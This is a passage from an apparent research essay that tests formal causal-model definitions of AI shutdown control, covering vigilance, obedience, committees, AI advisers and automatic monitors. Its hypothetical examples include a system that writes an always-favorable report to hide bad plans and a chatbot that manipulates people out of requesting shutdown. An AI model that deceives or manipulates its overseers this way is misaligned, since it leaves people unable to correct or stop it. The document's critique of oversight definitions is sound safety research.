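1. Split R into a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part is H. The hidden part, W, is "button" or "speech", and H and W together determine R.
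2. Make W an outside factor of the coarse model.
3. Give each value of W the probability that it has in the fine model, given H=0 and the parents of R. Here W is "button" with probability 0.9 if M=0 and 0.2 if M=1.
4. Reconstruct R from H and W, and apply the old equation for S. This gives S=0 if H=0 and W is "button", and S=1 otherwise.
5. Draw an edge from M to S, because the distribution of W depends on M.

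The intervention do(H=0) in the coarse model now corresponds to a soft intervention in the fine one. It replaces the equation for R with a random draw that gives "button" 90% of the time and "speech" 10%, or 20% and 80% if the chatbot steers. With this translation, Xia and Bareinboim prove that the two models agree on every observational, interventional and counterfactual probability that can be stated in the coarse variables.

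In their insurance example, claims are approved with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under another, and the modeler merges the two plans into a single value, "cheap". One company sells the better plan four times as often as the worse one, and a second company does the reverse. Setting the plan to "cheap" then gives an approval probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for the first company's customers and 0.26 for the second's. In the fine model, the company affects approval only through the plan, but the coarse model also needs a direct edge from company to approval.

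The edge from M to S arises for the same reason. A graph with only the path M → H → S implies that M can't affect S under do(H=0), yet the probability of shutdown is 0.9 for one value of M and 0.2 for the other. The extra edge also matters when learning from data. In an experiment with colored images of digits, Xia and Bareinboim merged the images into "light" and "dark" and trained neural networks to estimate a causal effect. The error of the network with the extra edge fell with more samples, but the network without it could not learn the correct answer.

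An auditor who sees the extra edge learns that the system can affect shutdown by a route other than whether the person asks. But the auditor cannot tell from the edge whether the system has changed how it responds to requests or only how people make them. To find out, the auditor has to go back to R.

The number is an average over realisations, so it does not guarantee anything about any one of them. If the probability is 0.9, a person whose way of asking is drawn at random has a 0.9 chance of success, but somebody who speaks has no chance. The weights in the average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose one situation in ten is an emergency, people in an emergency always shout, and people in calm situations always use the button if they ask. The average under do(H=0) is again 0.9, even though the chatbot never stops in an emergency.

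The average may also differ from the success rate in the records. Suppose that people ask in every emergency but in only a tenth of calm situations. In 100 situations, 10 of them emergencies, they make 10 requests in emergencies and 9 in calm situations, and only the 9 succeed. The observed success rate is 9/19, or about 0.47. The average is higher, at 0.9, because do(H=0) imposes a request in every situation, including the 81 calm ones in which nobody would have asked.

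### Average, worst case or undefined

Xia and Bareinboim consider other ways to interpret an ambiguous intervention. They call taking the minimum or maximum "somewhat arbitrary and extreme", and doubt that practitioners would mean either. They also consider using whichever realisation would have occurred without the intervention. This option doesn't cover people who would not have asked at all, such as everyone with L=1, and obedience largely concerns such people. It also introduces confounding, because the outside factors that determine how a person asks would then affect S directly.

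Their case for averaging is convincing for insurance, where a customer choosing a cheap plan may want to know the typical result, but it is weaker for control. Someone who asks whether people can shut a system down may well mean the minimum, because a request that fails could be the one that matters. A third option is to treat do(H=0) as undefined whenever its realisations have different effects, which is close to what Dong recommends for total cholesterol. The table shows the probability of shutdown under do(H=0) for each reading.

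| Case | Average | Worst case | Undefined if realisations differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of requests use the button | 0.9 | 0 | no verdict |
| Even mix | 0.5 | 0 | no verdict |
| Chatbot steers people toward speech | 0.2 | 0 | no verdict |
| Everyone uses the button | 1 | 0 | no verdict |
| Speech also stops the chatbot, any mix | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is useful for forecasting what a known group of people with stable habits will do. If a company expects 10,000 requests a year and 90% of them will use the button, it can predict that about 1,000 will fail and decide whether repairing the microphone is worth the cost. The forecast depends on those habits staying the same, so it is a poor basis for judging a system that can influence them.

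The worst case suits guarantees. It does not depend on how often people use each way of asking, so steering cannot change it. It also comes closest to what Carey and Everitt's definition seems meant to capture. But somebody has to list the realisations, and if the list includes a whisper from the next room, or a request in a language the system has never encountered, every system scores 0. Some requests should arguably fail. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, a model may check a signature before it stops, and a system that obeys only signed requests would score 0 if the list included unsigned ones from strangers. A worst-case verdict therefore needs a published list of the requests the system has to obey.

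Treating the intervention as undefined is most useful while someone is still building the model, because it forces the modeler to use R and report two results, 1 for the button and 0 for speech, instead of a single figure that could hide a broken microphone. Applied strictly, though, this approach would give no verdict even if the button worked with probability 1 and speech with probability 0.9999. Dong accepts small ambiguities, since coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases. How small they must be depends on how much harm a failed request would do. One failure in 10,000 is trivial for a chatbot that talks too long, but it may be unacceptable for a system that controls a power station.

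## What the human is modelled as seeing

The test for vigilance compares running with stopping, given the values of H's parents. Whether a person counts as vigilant therefore depends on which edges the modeler draws into H. Redrawing those edges can change the classification from vigilant to careless even though nobody in the system acts differently.

### A plan, a report and an occasional inspection

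Suppose that a system proposes a plan and writes a report on it, and that a person reads the report before deciding whether to let the system run. One plan in five is bad, but the report is always favorable. The equations are:

- Q is "bad" with probability 0.2 and "good" with probability 0.8
- R = "good", whatever Q is
- H = 0 if R = "bad", and H = 1 otherwise
- S = H
- U = 0 if S = 0; if S = 1, U is +1 for a good plan and −1 for a bad one

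R is a decision of the system, whose policy is to write "good" every time, and R is the only parent of H. Since R never varies, it carries no information about the plan, and

E[U | R = "good"] = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

Shutdown would give 0, so the person does not need to request it and is vigilant with probability 1. The policy is also obedient and cautious, so it is shutdown instructable.

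Now let the person open the plan itself 1% of the time, at random, and stop the system if the plan is bad. Q then appears in the equation for H, so the modeler draws an edge from Q to H. When the plan is bad, the system runs unless the person happens to inspect it:

E[U | R = "good", Q = "bad"] = 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 0 = −0.99.

This is below 0, so a vigilant human would request shutdown every time the plan is bad. The person does so in only 1% of these cases, so vigilance fails with probability 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. The policy is no longer shutdown instructable, although the inspections raise the expected utility from 0.6 to 0.602.

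Another modeler describes the same inspecting person with an extra variable, G, for what the person saw of the plan. G equals Q in 1% of cases and is "nothing" in the rest, and H = 0 if R or G is "bad". The parents of H are now R and G. If G is "nothing", running has an expected utility of 0.6, as before, and the person need not request shutdown. If G is "good", running has an expected utility of 1, and if G is "bad", the person stops the system. So the human is again vigilant with probability 1. Yet the models with and without G make the same predictions about Q, R, H, S and U under every intervention on those variables.

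### Causes and information

The verdicts differ because the definition of vigilance treats the parents of H as information that the human has. Carey and Everitt describe the expectation as using "the human's available information", and in a later proposition they call the parents of H the human's observations. This reading is correct for decision variables. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an edge into a decision an information link, and counts a variable as observed exactly when it is a parent of the decision. But H is a structure variable, so its parents are just the variables in its equation, and people do not always know what causes their choices. Q affects the inspecting person's request one time in a hundred. The other 99 times they do not know Q, but the model with the edge from Q treats them as knowing the quality of every plan.

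The model with G isn't obviously better, though. In that model, vigilance depends on how a person uses information, not on how much they gather, so someone who could open every plan but opens only one in a hundred still counts as vigilant. A modeler who thinks the person should have looked more often has a reason to keep Q as a parent. Carey and Everitt's comments support using G, since they write that a human can be vigilant with any amount of information, and that knowing more about the agent's future policy lets the human request shutdown less often.

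If vigilance depends only on what the person saw, a system can benefit from showing them little. An honest report would have given an expected utility of 0.8 instead of 0.6, because the person would have stopped every bad plan. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts a false signal as deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal were true. If the system earns reward by running, a favorable report on a bad plan meets this definition, but the person who reads it still counts as vigilant.

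Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The example shows that this claim is too strong in general. The claim holds when running the system is worse on average than stopping it, given what the person knows. If more than half of the plans were bad, a person who let the system run because of the constant report would not be vigilant. The person would also fail to be vigilant if they let the system run on a report that read "good" only for bad plans, since the expectation uses the system's actual policy, not the person's beliefs about it. But a system whose plans are mostly good can write "good" every time and hide all the bad ones. Carey lists as an open problem how to give an AI system an incentive to supply all the information that the overseer needs to stay vigilant.

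The extra edge also affects non-obstruction. Suppose the inspecting person now loses 10 from a bad plan instead of 1, but behaves as before. The expected utility falls to 0.8 − 0.198 × 10 = −1.18, below the 0 that shutdown would give. If Q is a parent of H, the person was already failing to be vigilant whenever a bad plan went uninspected, and is still vigilant in every other context. The change in values therefore preserves vigilance, and the policy is obstructive. If G is the parent instead, running after seeing nothing now has an expected utility of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. The person lets the system run anyway, and so loses vigilance. Carey and Everitt's theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance, so this change does not show the policy to be obstructive, although the person loses just as much.

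### Arguments that do nothing

In Carey and Everitt's formalism, every argument of an equation gets an edge, even if its value never makes a difference. For the person who never inspects anything, a modeler can write H as a function of R and Q whose value doesn't depend on Q. The person makes the same requests as before, but Q is now a parent of H, the expected utility of running given a bad plan is −1, and vigilance fails with probability 0.2.

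The natural fix is a convention that an equation keeps an argument only if changing its value, with the others held fixed, can change the result. Once the modeler has chosen the variables, each equation then has only one possible set of parents, and the person who never inspects counts as vigilant however the modeler writes the equation.

The convention doesn't change the result for the person who inspects 1% of plans, because Q is not idle in their equation. If they inspect a share p of the plans, vigilance fails with probability 0.2(1 − p), which is 0.198 for 1% and 0.19998 for 0.01%. But at p = 0, Q becomes idle, so the edge disappears and the probability drops to 0. Someone who cannot inspect every plan can therefore become fully vigilant by inspecting none.

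An argument can also matter only in situations that never arise. Suppose a person would open the plan if the report were unfavorable, and would stop the system if the plan proved bad. Q is not idle, because it affects the person's decision when R is "bad". But R is never "bad", so this person never opens a plan and behaves exactly like the one who never inspects. This person still fails to be vigilant with probability 0.2.

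A worse problem is that a negligent person can count as vigilant under the convention. Suppose the report is honest, so that R = Q, and the person ignores it and always runs the system. With R as a parent of H, vigilance fails with probability 0.2, as it should, since in those cases the person runs the system despite a warning. But R has no effect on H, because the equation is H = 1. If the modeler drops R, H has no parents, the expected utility of running is 0.6, and the person counts as vigilant.

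| What the person does | Report | Parents of H | E[U] | Probability that vigilance fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never inspects | always "good" | R | 0.6 | 0 |
| Never inspects | always "good" | R and an idle Q | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Would inspect after a bad report | always "good" | R and Q | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Inspects 1% of plans | always "good" | R and Q | 0.602 | 0.198 |
| Inspects 1% of plans | always "good" | R and G | 0.602 | 0 |
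| Ignores the report | honest | an idle R | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ignores the report | honest | none | 0.6 | 0 |

The closest published procedure is the minimal reduction that Everitt and colleagues use. It removes an information link if the graph alone shows that the observation cannot help the decision-maker, given what else they observe. Its criterion is whether the observation could be useful, whereas the convention's is whether the person uses it. If H were treated as a decision, the reduction would keep the edge from the honest report and so would identify the negligent person. It would also keep an idle edge from Q, because the quality of the plan affects U directly, and so would class as negligent someone who had no way of seeing the plan.

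Neither rule can distinguish information that a person ignored from information they never had, because a single list of parents has to record both what influences the request and what the person can observe. Influence models already give each decision variable its own list of observations. A modeler could do the same for H, alongside its equation, and compute vigilance from that list. Someone would still have to decide whether an unopened plan belongs on the list, but readers could see and challenge that decision, which is now implicit in the choice of a function's arguments.

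### Removing the manipulation variable

In the chatbot example, the parents of H are M (manipulation) and L (the person's values). Under the manipulate-and-obey policy, M = 1 and O = H. A modeler who has only observed this version of the chatbot may leave M out. This modeler fits the equation for H to what the person does and writes H = 1 − L, rather than cutting the edge from M to H and keeping H = L. The fitted equation gives correct predictions for every intervention on the remaining variables.

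Without M in the model, the human still fails to be vigilant with probability 1/2, but the apparent cause changes. When the model includes M, setting M to 0 raises the probability of vigilance from 1/2 to 1. When it omits M, no decision of the agent has a path to H, and the human just seems disposed to ask for the opposite of what suits them. Strictly, this is no longer a shutdown problem, since Carey and Everitt require such a path.

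When M is missing, their algorithm for choosing a policy that meets the three conditions also gives a worse result. With M in the model and a reward for running, it selects the respect-and-obey policy, and the person's expected utility is 1/2. Without M, the chatbot can choose only how O depends on H. Following the request leaves the person non-vigilant, while inverting it or always running is disobedient. Because the model omits the behaviour that the chatbot needed to stop, the only policy left is to shut down regardless of the request, which has an expected utility of 0 and deprives the person of a useful chatbot.

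Adding a variable for the person's impression, like the G that made the inspecting person vigilant, doesn't help here. Let G = M xor L be what the person believes suits them, and let H = G. Under manipulation, G=1 occurs only when L=0, so running has an expected utility of −1 given G=1, and the person should have asked for shutdown. Unlike an unopened plan, which gives no information about Q, a systematically false impression reveals the value of L to anyone who knows the chatbot's policy. The person doesn't know the policy, but the calculation assumes they do.

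### Manipulation and error

Vigilance is the same with and without M because it does not depend on why a request was wrong. Definitions that separate manipulation from error do depend on this, so they need a variable for the influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision-making by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason. *Alignment of Language Agents* does not require intent. Under its definition, an agent manipulates a human if the human registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits the agent, because the agent has bypassed their rational deliberation, put them in a faulty mental state or threatened them with a penalty. The benefit condition is meant to exclude the AI system's errors, not the human's. In the model without M, nothing passes from the chatbot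 to the person before the request, so neither definition can apply, and the bad request counts as the person's own mistake.

Definitions based on intent fail in the same way. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent as the one it chose. When L is a fair coin, manipulation gains the chatbot nothing, because the chatbot runs half the time either way. Suppose instead that four in five people have L=0. An obedient chatbot then runs with probability 0.8 if it manipulates and 0.2 if it does not. If the people with L=0 were certain to ask for more, the chatbot would have no reason to manipulate them, so it intends their request. But Ward and colleagues also require that the agent's decision be able to influence the outcome. If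 the model omits M, the decision cannot influence the request, so the chatbot no longer counts as intending it.

The causal model can also represent the agent's own beliefs, in which case an auditor could not settle the question by leaving out M. The auditor would need to know whether the chatbot's model of the world includes its effect on people, which may be hard to find out.

A proof that an incentive is absent has the same weakness. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that an agent has no incentive to control a variable X if the graph has no directed path from its decision through X to its utility. The proof is sound, but an auditor who has omitted M would apply it to the wrong graph. Carey's thesis has a small example of how easy it is to use the wrong graph. An agent chooses D to be 0 or 1, and W = D. In one model U = W + D, and in another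 U = 2D. Both models give the same distribution under every policy, but the agent has an incentive to control W only in the first. Setting W to 0 while D = 1 distinguishes the models, because U is then 1 in the first and 2 in the second.

The corresponding test for the chatbot is to change M. A person who can be manipulated and a person who always asks for the opposite of what suits them leave identical records as long as M=1, but their records differ once the chatbot stops manipulating. An AI adviser who shapes the decision can drop out of a model just as M did, and the same kind of test would reveal the adviser's influence.

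Even with M in the model, someone has to decide what counts as manipulation (M=1). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Testing for vigilance avoids that dispute but cannot replace a test of manipulation. A person whom nobody has influenced can fail to be vigilant through carelessness, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent might manipulate a human into being vigilant.

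## A committee, or a person with an AI adviser, treated as one decider

The human node H can stand for several deciders at once. A company may require three reviewers to vote before it shuts a system down, or an operator may ask an AI model what to do. If the modeler draws either case as a single node, the model shows what follows from the final decision but not who determined it. Barrett and colleagues list systems with no single controller, and systems whose controller is part human and part AI, among the cases their safety-engineering analysis has not yet fully addressed.

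### Three reviewers and a majority vote

Let V1, V2 and V3 be the votes of three reviewers, with 0 for shutdown and 1 for letting the system run. The equations are:

- V1, V2 and V3 are each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently of one another
- H = 0 if at least two of the votes are 0, and H = 1 otherwise
- S = H

The committee fully controls shutdown. Under do(H=0) the system stops with probability 1, and under do(H=1) it runs with probability 1. Four combinations of votes give H=0, but all four stop the system, so do(H=0) is unambiguous. A later section gives the formal test for merging variables.

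Now suppose the human node is the first reviewer's vote. Under do(V1=0), the system stops if at least one of the other two votes for shutdown, which has probability 3/4. Under do(V1=1), it stops only if both do, which has probability 1/4. The first reviewer's vote therefore changes the result half the time, when the other two disagree. No reviewer can force a stop alone, so the system is disobedient to each of them, but any two can, since do(V1=0, V2=0) stops the system however the third votes.

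The figure of one half depends on how the others vote. If the other two each vote for shutdown independently and only 10% of the time, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If all three reviewers always vote alike, perhaps because they read the same report, changing any single vote doesn't change the outcome, so no reviewer has any influence, although the committee still has full control.

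The voting rule matters too. The table keeps the independent, even votes and varies the rule.

| Rule | Probability of S=0 under do(H=0) | Probability of S=0 under do(V1=0) | Probability that one vote changes the result | Votes needed to guarantee a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for shutdown is enough | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shutdown must be unanimous | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
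| A randomly chosen reviewer decides | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 |

If the human node is H, the committee's combined decision, all four rules look the same. If it is V1, one reviewer's vote, the ranking of the rules depends on what is measured. Each reviewer's vote affects the outcome most often under majority voting, but only the first rule lets every reviewer stop the system alone.

Merging the reviewers can also change who seems to be at fault. Suppose the system harms everyone when it runs (U = −1), the first reviewer always votes to stop it, and the other two always vote to let it run. With H as the human node, the system is obedient but the committee is not vigilant. With V1 as the human node, the human is vigilant but the system is disobedient. The system isn't shutdown instructable in either model, since Carey and Everitt's theorem rules that out for a harmful system. But someone using the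 first model would retrain the reviewers, while someone using the second would change the voting rule.

### "Humans", "anyone" and humanity

Official documents differ on who must have control. The European Union's Code of Practice refers to "humans" losing the ability to shut down a model. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Commission released this voluntary code in July 2025. Barrett and colleagues quote both the code and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which instead describes systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control". The 2026 edition keeps this idea, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

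If "anyone" means a single person who can force a stop, the majority-vote system is outside anyone's control, which is odd because any two reviewers can switch it off. If groups count, or if changing the result half the time is enough, the system is under control. The same wording is easy to satisfy in other cases. A system that obeys only the thief who stole it is still under someone's control, although its developers can't stop it. The word "humans" doesn't settle this case, because only one human can shut the system down.

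A model of humanity's control has to include people outside the committee. Their opinions do not appear in the equation for H, so intervening on them does not change H unless those people choose the reviewers or can overrule them. Each person would have little influence even if everybody could vote. If about 8 billion people voted at random, one person's vote would decide the result in roughly one of every 112,000 elections, though humanity as a whole would have full control.

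| Who has to be able to stop the system | Majority of three reviewers | System that obeys only a thief |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone", meaning one person alone | not under control | under control |
| "Anyone", including groups | under control | under control |
| "Humans", meaning those responsible, acting together | under control | not under control |
| "Humans", meaning each person responsible | not under control | not under control |
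| Humanity as a whole | depends on whether the reviewers answer to others | not under control |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It calls whatever sets the goals an "entity". An entity can be a person, a company or a loosely organised research community, and it can contain smaller entities with goals of their own. In one example, a delivery company's driver steals the truck and the parcels. He achieves his goal and the company doesn't achieve its own, so only he is in control. The paper concludes that control is always relative to who has it and at what level.

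On this account, the committee and the outvoted reviewer can get different verdicts without contradiction. Chin and colleagues also exclude goals that would come about without any action. So a reviewer who wants the system off, and whose two colleagues always vote for shutdown, gets that result every time but isn't in control of it. The causal test gives the same verdict, because intervening on that reviewer's vote has no effect.

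Chin and colleagues discuss control at three scales: individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. A group's members, unlike an individual, can have goals that conflict with the group's. Humanity lacks the defined authority, explicit objectives and deliberately designed process for pursuing them that a coordinated group has. This makes a node for humanity hard to interpret, because it is unclear what act do(H=0) would represent. Chin and colleagues cite the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals as an exception, in which humanity noticed a problem, decided what to do and did it.

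Representing a group as a single node can be misleading even when the group is small and has a formal procedure. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the Gwangju massacre, with an offensive slogan that an AI tool had allegedly generated. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process and that some signed off without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. A model with an edge from the approvers' decision to the slogan would therefore represent them as having control that they didn't have.

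### An operator who follows an AI's advice

Suppose now that one operator makes the final decision after reading an AI adviser's recommendation. Let A be the recommendation and J the operator's own judgment, with 0 again standing for shutdown. The equations are:

- K is "defer" with probability 0.95 and "decide" with probability 0.05
- H = A if K = "defer", and H = J if K = "decide"
- S = H

Intervening on H, the single node for the operator and adviser together, always determines whether the system stops. But if the adviser recommends running the system, changing the operator's own judgment to "stop", do(J=0), stops it with a probability of only 0.05. If the operator would have let it run, changing the adviser's recommendation to "stop", do(A=0), stops it with probability 0.95. The human has full control according to the one-node model, while the model with separate nodes shows that the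 adviser usually decides. The one-node result would be the same even if the operator deferred every time.

The adviser may be the system that the operator is supervising. Its advice is then one of the system's decisions before the request, D1 in Carey and Everitt's scheme, and the vigilance condition covers how that advice affects the human. If the adviser is a separate product, a modeler can include it in H. Obedience then requires the system to follow H, whether or not any part of H is human.

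How often an operator defers to the advice cannot be determined from a log of decisions alone. Suppose the final decision matches the advice 95% of the time. The operator may be deferring, or may be reaching the same conclusion without relying on the advice. If the operator defers in a share d of decisions, the operator's own judgment agrees with the advice in a share g, and the two are statistically independent, then the share of matches is d + (1 − d)g. The table shows three operators with the same record.

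| Share of decisions deferred (d) | Share of own judgments that agree with the advice (g) | Share of matches in the log | Probability that changing J changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

An auditor could test whether operators use their own judgment or defer to the AI adviser by asking them to write down their judgment before they see the advice, then counting how often they stick to it when the advice differs. The exercise might itself make operators defer less, so the result could overstate their usual independence.

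Adding more reviewers can make the adviser more influential. Suppose three reviewers vote by majority, and each independently defers to the same adviser 95% of the time. All three think that the system should stop, but the adviser recommends running it. The system stops only if at least two of them act on their own judgment, which has probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

A single operator would have stopped it 5% of the time, while the committee stops it less than 1% of the time. If any one of the three members could shut it down, it would be stopped 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the time. The reviewers could easily share an AI adviser, or at least use advisers from the same supplier. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in late 2025.

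### Whether chosen deference is a use of control

One could object that the operator has lost nothing, because deferring was the operator's choice and may have been a good one. Suppose the operator's judgment is right 80% of the time and the adviser's is right 95% of the time. If the operator defers 95% of the time, the final decision is right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8, or about 0.94. Patients who usually take their doctor's advice have not lost control of their treatment. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about a shepherd, who has meaningful control of the flock through the dog without commanding each sheep.

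A causal model can represent this objection with another variable, P, for the operator's policy on when to defer. Setting P to "always decide alone" gives H = J, so the operator's judgment determines the outcome every time. The 5% figure then measures how often the operator chooses to use this power, and is only weak evidence of how much the operator has.

This is a good objection, but it assumes that the operator can tell when to change P and can do so in time. A shepherd can see the flock and notice the dog's mistakes, but an operator who sees only the advice may not notice the adviser's. If the adviser starts recommending in every case that the system run, and this is right half the time, the operator's decisions are right with probability 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.515. Being free to change P doesn't help the operator until they discover the problem. Chin and colleagues write that users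 often defer to flawed AI recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it is unclear who has the authority to intervene.

Deferring to an adviser can also make it harder to stop. Chin and colleagues describe experiments in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. These people then solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. An operator in this position could still decide alone, but would make worse decisions than if they had never relied on the adviser.

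The choice also has effects that no individual operator controls. Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity could lose control as local delegations, many of them rational, gradually accumulate. Suppose 1,000 operators each choose to defer to the same adviser 95% of the time because it improves their own decisions. A single bad recommendation then determines about 950 decisions at once. No operator chose this outcome, and one operator who changes P can prevent only one of the mistakes.

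Deference is therefore a use of control when the person can recognise bad advice and take over before it does harm. The deference rate alone does not show whether they can. A better test would give operators some deliberately flawed advice in a simulation and record whether they notice, how long they take, and how well they decide without the adviser. Barrett and colleagues note that the literature has a term, passive loss of control, for people who stop exercising meaningful oversight. A definition that counted every voluntary delegation as control would rule out much of what this term describes.

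### When a group counts as one agent

Modelers who merge several people into one node often also assume that the group acts like a single person with a goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) provides a formal test of this assumption. Under this test, a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The members need not have a leader or the same objectives.

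The test uses mechanised causal models, in which each ordinary variable, such as a vote or an outcome, has a mechanism variable that determines its equation. The mechanism for a decision is the decider's policy, and the mechanism for an outcome describes how the outcome depends on its causes. Mechanisms have equations too, and these can form cycles, because two people can each adjust their policy to the other's. A solution is a setting of the mechanisms that satisfies all of their equations. In a game, this can be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. A model can have several solutions, each of which yields an ordinary causal model.

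In this framework, a decider is an agent with a given utility function if its policy is rational for every setting of the other mechanisms. The main standard of rationality is best response, which means maximising expected utility given everyone else's policy. Anything counts as an agent if the given utility function is constant, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

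Ordinary causal abstraction requires the coarse and fine models to agree after interventions on variables, such as fixing a vote. Mechanised abstraction requires them to agree after interventions on mechanisms, such as changing a voter's preferences. It therefore needs a second map, ω, alongside the coarsening map τ. While τ translates the values of variables, ω translates settings of the fine mechanisms into settings of the coarse ones. For every intervention y that ω can translate, the following must be equal:

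- the set of distributions of τ(V) across all solutions of the fine model under y
- the set of distributions of V* across all solutions of the coarse model under ω(y)

Here V is the set of the fine model's ordinary variables, and V* is the coarse model's. The two sets must also match when nobody intervenes. A coarse model that passes this test predicts both what the group's actions would cause and how the group would change its behavior in new circumstances. In a strong mechanised abstraction, every setting of a coarse mechanism must also correspond to some setting of the fine mechanisms.

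Jørgensen and colleagues show that two agents can fail this test even if they want exactly the same thing. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If each plays a best response to the other, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both solutions, because neither agent gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick (1, 1). The coarse model therefore lacks one of the fine model's solutions, so it is not a mechanised abstraction. Fixing both choices gives the same payoff in either model, so the failure appears only when the test covers how the agents choose.

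The same numbers could describe two operators who must both turn a key to stop a system. Both would prefer to stop it, but either one loses by turning a key alone, so they may leave it running. A modeler who treats them as one rational person would predict a shutdown. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the merged model works if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, since both then choose 1. So whether the operators form a single agent depends on how each reasons about the other, even when their goals and available actions stay the same.

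Merging two deciders into one can also correct a conclusion about their incentives. In an actor-critic system, a type of learning algorithm, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high prediction, so neither directly maximises the reward. An existing graphical test suggests that neither part has an incentive to influence its environment, although the whole system seems to have one. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a strong mechanised abstraction of the two-part model, which explains where the incentive comes from.

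Jørgensen and colleagues also apply the framework to voting, in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on its pollution level, and the coarse model treats each country as one agent. They changed the citizens' preferences and compared the coarse model's predictions with a baseline that assumed no change. Under median voting, the coarse model's error was 88.6% lower than the baseline's. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the coarse model's error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's. Part of that error must be due to chance, since the model could not predict which citizen would be chosen. Majority voting on a yes-or-no question is a form of median voting, so the first result is mildly encouraging for the committee of reviewers, though three people may behave less predictably than a large electorate.

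A group can control shutdown without being a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group's merged node cannot be a non-trivial agent in a strong mechanised abstraction if the members' policies never respond to changes in other mechanisms and the abstraction doesn't merge any values of the node's parents. Three reviewers who always toss coins meet these conditions, yet do(H=0) still stops the system with certainty. A merged node can also be an agent whose goal isn't the operator's. If an operator always defers to an adviser that chooses whatever keeps the system running longest, the adviser's goal best predicts their joint decisions, even though the operator makes every final decision.

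## A human and an automatic monitor who both stop the system

Once two reviewers have voted for shutdown, a third vote for it changes nothing, but most people would say that all three reviewers shut the system down. This treats each vote as an actual cause, meaning an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. One could similarly say that a human controlled a shutdown if their decision was an actual cause of it. Incident reports often address this kind of question, but the answer depends heavily on the choice of variables.

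### Two orders to stop

Suppose that an automatic monitor watches the system alongside the human, and that either can stop it. Let N be the monitor's signal, with 0 for an order to stop and 1 for no order. The equations are:

- H and N are each 0 or 1, depending on outside factors
- S = 0 if H = 0 or N = 0, and S = 1 otherwise

On the occasion in question, both order a stop, so H, N and S are all 0.

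The simplest test is the but-for test, under which the human's action caused the shutdown only if the system would have kept running without it. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) describe this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Under do(H=1), the monitor still orders a stop and S is still 0, so the human's action is not a cause by this test. The monitor's order is not a cause either, for the same reason, so the test identifies no cause of the shutdown.

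The result depends partly on which values H can take. Suppose the human could also have overruled the monitor by ordering the system to keep running, and the modeler adds this order as a third value of H. The system would have kept running if the human had given that order, so the request to stop now passes the but-for test. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers would obey the major if the orders conflicted. A model in which each officer can only order "march" or give no order cannot represent the major's higher rank.

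### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) keep the but-for test but let the modeler change some other variables before applying it. Their definition concerns the endogenous variables, which have their own equations. In a given model and context, X=x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. **AC1.** X=x and the outcome both happened.
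2. **AC2.** The modeler can divide the endogenous variables into a set Z, which includes X, and a set W, and can choose a new value for X and new values for W, such that:
   - (a) with X and W at their new values, the outcome does not happen;
   - (b) with X at its actual value, the outcome happens, even if only some of the variables in W take their new values and any of the variables in Z return to their actual values.
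3. **AC3.** X is minimal. If X combines several variables, no smaller combination meets the first two conditions.

Z represents the causal path from X to the outcome, and W is everything off that path. Part (a) is the but-for test in altered circumstances. Part (b) limits the alterations, so that a modeler cannot make X look important by interfering with the process that actually produced the outcome. AC3 removes irrelevant extras from a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

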